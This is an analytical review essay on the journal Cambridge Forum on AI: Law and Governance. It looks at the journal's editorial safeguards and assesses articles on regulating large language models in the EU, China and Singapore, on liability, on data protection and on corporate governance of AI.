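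An author whose subject fits no open call has to wait even longer, perhaps indefinitely. That commentary on the Canadian bill would not have fit naturally into any of the seven calls. Proposing a themed issue for it would have meant finding about seven other papers. The arrangement suits AI law especially poorly because a government can introduce or abandon a bill between two calls.

The other danger is that an issue reflects the people its guest editors already know. The sandbox issue was the last publication of Ruschemeier's research project, which the Daimler and Benz Foundation funded. Ruschemeier discloses this in the first sentence of the editorial. A scholar who has spent years on a subject is an obvious choice to edit an issue about it, but also has views on which questions matter and who has answered them well. Open calls help to correct for this if they stay open long enough. The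 call on private law enforcement allowed four weeks for abstracts, which favours people who had already heard about the issue.

As a safeguard, the journal has guest editors recommend decisions on papers and an editor-in-chief make them. This safeguard is weakest when the same person holds both posts. Ebers, an editor-in-chief, edited the first issue with Cristina Poncibò of the University of Turin. Chowdhury or Ma could have made the final decisions on its papers, but the issue's page has no statement of who did. Few people had heard of the journal then, so it is understandable that a founding editor put together its first issue. That reason does not apply to the liability issue, which Ebers is also editing, because by then other scholars had come forward to edit six issues. A line in each editorial naming the editor-in-chief who made the decisions would solve the problem.

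## What Cambridge Forum has published on regulating AI

The first themed issue of Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance, edited by Martin Ebers and Cristina Poncibò, is about regulating large language models. Its 16 pieces came out between 6 January and 7 March 2025. Several of the laws they discuss have since changed, so some of the arguments can now be compared with what happened.

### How the editors compare legal systems

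In their editorial for Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance, Poncibò and Ebers compare legal systems by what each government most wants to protect. The EU puts fundamental rights, transparency and accountability first and sets stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. China regulates mainly to control content and protect national security, although it also wants its companies to compete with foreign ones. The United States has no comprehensive federal law and leaves companies a lot of freedom. Singapore prefers rules it can adapt quickly. Because AI models cross borders, Poncibò and Ebers conclude that the world needs a more harmonised framework.

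That conclusion is hard to reach from their own comparison. If China and the EU regulate for different purposes, a common framework would have to avoid the question of purpose, or one of them would have to give up its own. Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa have an easier task in their article, because they discuss a common framework for the G7 countries, which are all democracies.

The American part of the comparison is thin. Poncibò and Ebers cite 2020 guidance from the Federal Trade Commission but omit President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which another contributor describes in detail. President Trump revoked the order two weeks after the editorial appeared, so their term "laissez-faire" fits the later policy better than the one in force when they wrote.

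### Pagallo's case against the EU AI Act

The article most critical of the EU is Pagallo's *LLMs meet the AI Act* (2025). Its subtitle, "Who's the sorcerer's apprentice?", refers to Goethe's poem about a pupil who casts a spell and cannot stop it. Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, suspects that the EU's lawmakers are apprentices, along with the obvious candidates, the companies that built large language models.

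In Pagallo's view, a law on technology fails if it stifles sound innovation or if legislators have to keep rewriting it. The EU adopted rules on electronic money in 2000, but PayPal and similar services soon made them obsolete, and the EU adopted a new directive in 2009. Its 2008 rules on civil aviation left drones to a patchwork of national authorities, and the EU replaced those rules in 2018. Legislators can reduce this danger by making rules technologically neutral, so that they apply in the same way whatever the technology.

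The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, aimed for this. It regulated uses of AI according to their risk, banning the riskiest, placing heavy duties on high-risk uses and placing few or no duties on the rest. A program that sorts job applications would be in the same risk category whether it ran on hand-written rules or a neural network.

ChatGPT disrupted this scheme because a general-purpose model has no single use whose risk can be ranked. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed amendments that used the term "foundation model" 62 times. The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and such models can count as a "systemic risk". A regulator may therefore have to decide whether a product is AI, whether it contains a general-purpose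 model, whether that model poses a systemic risk, and how risky the product's use is. Pagallo says the result "looks like a legal monster" that combines the drawbacks of regulating a technology with those of regulating its uses.

Pagallo also complains that the Act requires an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights for only some high-risk uses. It leaves most low-risk software to voluntary codes, even though the data centres that run it can harm the environment. Another of Pagallo's complaints is that companies have to reconcile the Act with EU laws on personal data, medical devices, aviation and much else.

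These criticisms are stronger than the remedy. Pagallo regrets that the Act lost its technological neutrality, but ChatGPT made the neutral draft outdated in less than two years. Parliament added specific rules because the draft did not cover large language models, as Pagallo acknowledges. The historical examples also give the remedy little support, since the EU replaced those laws after nine and ten years, which is hardly too often. The Act also lets the Commission update some provisions without a new law. Pagallo mentions these powers but still expects the Act to become obsolete.

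Pagallo was nevertheless right that a revision would come soon. The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, a regulation that amends the Act, in November 2025, only 16 months after the Act became law. The Omnibus took effect six days before 2 August 2026, the date the article gives for the Act to be fully in operation. It gives organisations more time to comply and simplifies their administrative duties, according to ICS's *AI Omnibus enters into force*.

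Much of the trouble came from late technical standards, not from a new kind of AI that forced the EU to act, as Pagallo had feared. Under the Act, companies that follow an official European standard can presume that they comply with the corresponding legal duty. Without the standards, they have to work out the details themselves. The first of these standards for AI reached public consultation only on 30 October 2025. In his response paper in the same issue, Sebastian Hallensleben came closer to what went wrong with his narrower warning that generative AI was too immature for reliable standards.

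### China: control of content and help for industry

Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, examine how China has tried to both promote and control generative AI. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance had all released AI products for the public. The government wanted these products to succeed but feared that they would produce material that threatened national security or social stability.

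China's main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services open to the public, but not models that a company keeps for its own staff. Providers must prevent illegal or harmful content and carry out security assessments before launching a service. In return, companies get clearer rules and official encouragement to build a domestic industry. Zou and Zhang see a tension between these aims but think China's framework could significantly influence AI governance elsewhere.

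That last claim is the weakest. Other governments could copy China's pre-launch security assessment, but it matters there largely because the state already decides what people may publish. A country that strongly protects free speech could adopt the procedure but would still have to decide what to test for.

In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang (2024) argues that China's recent AI legislation offers the public little protection and mainly helps industry, by conveying information and coordinating those involved. Weak protection is compatible with strict censorship, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss a banned political subject can still give a user bad medical advice. An article on balance in Chinese regulation therefore needs to separate the safety of the state from that of the user. The editorial's summary lists content safety, national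 security and social stability as the main risks, which mostly concern the safety of the state.

### Singapore: guidance before law

Singapore's approach is almost the opposite of the EU's. It relies mainly on existing laws and adds voluntary guidelines, starting with a Model AI Governance Framework for companies in 2019. In *Governing intelligence*, Allen, Loo and Luna (2025), all of Singapore Management University, analyse how this system has developed and cautiously recommend it to countries that want a "collaborative, balanced, and consensual" approach without strict regulation.

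They address a real problem, since a parliament that legislates early may regulate the wrong thing, as the EU's first draft showed. Guidelines are easier to replace than laws. Singapore announced another model framework in January 2026, for AI agents that can act independently, and plans a council of ministries to coordinate its rules, according to Tech for Good Institute's *Tech Governance in Southeast Asia*. At the time, the EU was still negotiating the timetable of its 2024 law.

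It is less clear what happens when a company ignores the guidance. Issues in Science and Technology's *Where Is Singapore’s AI Regulation Headed?* questions whether voluntary guidelines are enough, given the risks of some applications. Companies in a small city-state have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the government, which may partly replace the fines used elsewhere. A larger country with more distant relations between business and government could copy the documents and get much less compliance. Allen and colleagues recognise this and say any country borrowing from the model must allow for different social and institutional conditions. The editorial is bolder and presents the model as a possible global reference.

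### Coordinating the regulators

Oscar Borgogno's *From principles to practice* (2025) starts from the fact that one model can concern several regulators at once. Suppose a bank uses a large language model to advise customers on loans. The financial supervisor will want to know whether the advice is sound and whether too many banks depend on the same model. The data protection authority will ask what happens to customers' records. The competition authority may worry about the power of the model's supplier. Each regulator can see part of the problem, and the bank may receive conflicting instructions.

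According to Poncibò and Ebers's summary, Borgogno wants a coordinated monitoring scheme that brings these authorities together, nationally and internationally. One of his examples is Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, in which the regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct work together. The other is the implementation of the EU AI Act, which requires national authorities and EU bodies to cooperate.

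The argument is weakest when it moves from these examples to international supervision. The British regulators answer to the same parliament and apply the same country's laws, and EU authorities share a treaty and a court. British and Chinese regulators have no such common institutions or laws, and they would disagree about which outputs of a model are harmful. They might also hesitate to share a company's confidential test results. Cooperation is more realistic on a narrow matter, such as reporting failures of a model that banks in many countries use, because financial supervisors already have international bodies and a common interest in avoiding a crisis.

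### Liability rules that never arrived

Teresa Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell's article examines who might be liable for harm from generative AI under the AI Act and the EU's proposed liability rules. The Act sets duties for companies and allows authorities to fine them, but a victim who wants compensation usually has to rely on other laws. The proposed revision of the Product Liability Directive would treat faulty software like other defective products, so a victim could claim against the maker without proving negligence. The proposed AI Liability Directive would make it easier for victims who still had to show fault to gather evidence and prove their case.

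The first proposal became law in late 2024, shortly before the article appeared, and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission announced in February 2025, about five weeks after the article came out, that it would withdraw the second. If a clinic's AI system recommends a dangerous dose, the patient can still bring a claim against the system's maker under the product rules. A claim that the clinic was careless depends on national law, without the help in proving it that the withdrawn directive would have given.

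The article is therefore only partly up to date. Its account of the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models is still useful, since those duties began to apply in August 2025. Readers need to check what it says about deadlines for high-risk systems against the AI Omnibus, and what it says about defective products against the final directive. Its analysis of the AI Liability Directive is now mostly of historical interest, though it still shows what victims lost. Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance has planned its later issue on liability around the new legal position, including how far data protection and copyright law can fill the gap.

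### Generative AI under older laws

Other articles in the first issue apply older laws to the new models. Hannah Ruschemeier's article, among the most concrete, covers data protection. EU law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but developers train models on huge collections of text from the internet and may be unable to find or remove one person's data. The law also requires companies to collect only what they need for a stated purpose, while the makers of a general-purpose model want as much data as possible for purposes they can't yet list. Unlike the proposed liability rules, both provisions were already law.

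Jerome De Cooman adapts a test from EU customs law to judge how much a human contributed to a work made with AI. The EU decides where a product comes from partly by asking where it underwent "substantial transformation". De Cooman wants to protect artists from a market in which buyers prefer human work but can't recognise it, and so pay less for everything. The comparison is ingenious, but an artist's free and creative choices leave much less evidence than manufacturing, for which customs officers can request invoices and factory records.

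### AI in the boardroom

The issue on AI and the corporation, which has been appearing since 2026, moves from laws on AI to the companies that use it. In their opening paper, the guest editors set out five tensions. AI could help companies meet their standards of good governance or widen the gap between those standards and what they do. Companies must decide whether to handle AI through scattered compliance teams or a unified system. Directors feel pressure to adopt AI quickly but remain responsible for its mistakes. AI can make long company reports easier to read but add errors that are hard to spot. When people talk about AI as if it were a person, they may forget which humans made the decision.

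The paper illustrates the fourth tension with a small test. The guest editors asked ChatGPT whether Shell or BP looked after its people better. The answer left out health and safety and gave wrong diversity figures for BP. When they asked about deaths and injuries, its figures were made up. They then uploaded both companies' annual reports to Microsoft Copilot, which did much better and found one death at BP and four at Shell. Since they changed both the software and the documents, the test can't show which made the difference, though the documents probably mattered more.

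Errors of this kind could spread. The paper draws on Chiu's *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting* (2025) for the idea of a "reporting chain" that runs from companies to investors, analysts and regulators. If the readers of company reports all use the same few models, they may all make the same mistake.

The guest editors are interested in public benefit corporations as a way to fill the gap in governance. These are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI's version goes further, because its directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security issues. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021 and has a Long-Term Benefit Trust with power to elect directors. The guest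 editors admit that public benefit status guarantees little, because a company can drift towards profit or give up the status, as Elon Musk's xAI had done by May 2024.

Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA is more critical of OpenAI's arrangement, arguing in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that Delaware designed the benefit corporation for businesses that add a public purpose, while OpenAI used it to make profit legitimate in an organisation that already had a mission. According to the abstract on LexBlog, the structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers".

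Anthropic's trust may protect the board from investors who want quicker profits, which is much of what the guest editors hope a public benefit corporation will do. It also gives shareholders less power to object if the directors make a bad decision about safety. The guest editors propose a simpler lawsuit over failures in AI governance, open to shareholders and possibly to others harmed by a company. Such a lawsuit would therefore matter more at Anthropic than at a company whose shareholders elect the whole board. The guest editors do not work out exactly who could sue or what they would have to prove.

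### Employees and the duties of directors

The strongest other article from 2026 is Ahern's, on what directors owe employees when a company replaces their work with AI. Directors must act in the best interests of the company, and common-law countries define those interests differently. In the strictest model, they are the shareholders' interests. British law requires directors to consider employees too, but as a way to promote the company's success. Ahern also examines definitions more generous to employees, drawing on the laws of Canada, New Zealand and India.

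The difference matters less than one might expect, because courts rarely second-guess directors' business decisions and employees generally cannot sue on the company's behalf, a right that belongs to shareholders. A board that considers its staff and then dismisses them has probably met its duty under most of these laws. Ahern therefore looks beyond the duty and urges boards to consult and retrain employees, partly because the public may punish companies that treat their workers badly.

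This is a convincing account of why company law does little for workers, but its solution relies on boards caring about their reputation. Bad publicity that might make a well-known bank back down is less of a threat to a supplier few customers have heard of. Employment law would be a more obvious place for a binding duty to consult or retrain workers.

### Catastrophic risk

None of these articles deals mainly with severe or catastrophic risk from advanced AI, and no title in the first issue suggests that subject. Pagallo comes closest, briefly discussing the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pagallo accepts that some of the risks are real but finds the warning unconvincing coming from Sam Altman, who signed it while OpenAI carried on as before. The criticism of Altman may be fair, but it has no bearing on how large the danger is.

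Pagallo treats the AI Act's rules on systemic risk mainly as a problem of definition. The rules cover large-scale harm to public health and safety, so it would have been natural to examine whether they could prevent a disaster. Pagallo does not, which is a serious omission in a journal on AI governance.

### Who has used the articles

No parliamentary report, court judgment or regulator's guidance is known to have relied on an article from the journal. Academic use is easier to find, but the clearest example is the guest editors of the corporate issue citing Ahern's contribution to that issue. Ahern sits on Ireland's AI advisory forum and a European Commission expert group on company law, through which her arguments could reach policymakers.

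Citations are also harder to count because versions of some articles appear in a book. In August 2025, Cambridge published a handbook on generative AI and the law, which Ebers and Poncibò edited with two others. It includes *LLMs Meet the AI Act* (2025), *Navigating China’s Regulatory Approach to Generative AI* (2025) and *Singapore’s Evolving AI Governance Framework* (2025), all versions of articles in the journal's first issue. Readers may cite the handbook without having seen the journal.

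The Chief Justice of New South Wales chose the subject of the *2026 Harold Ford Lecture* (2026) after reading the handbook's chapter on corporate governance by Patrick O'Malley, one of the guest editors of the journal's corporate issue. According to the lecture, O'Malley wrote the chapter in May 2024, but it wasn't published until August 2025. The journal published its versions of the three shared pieces about seven months before the handbook and made them free to read.
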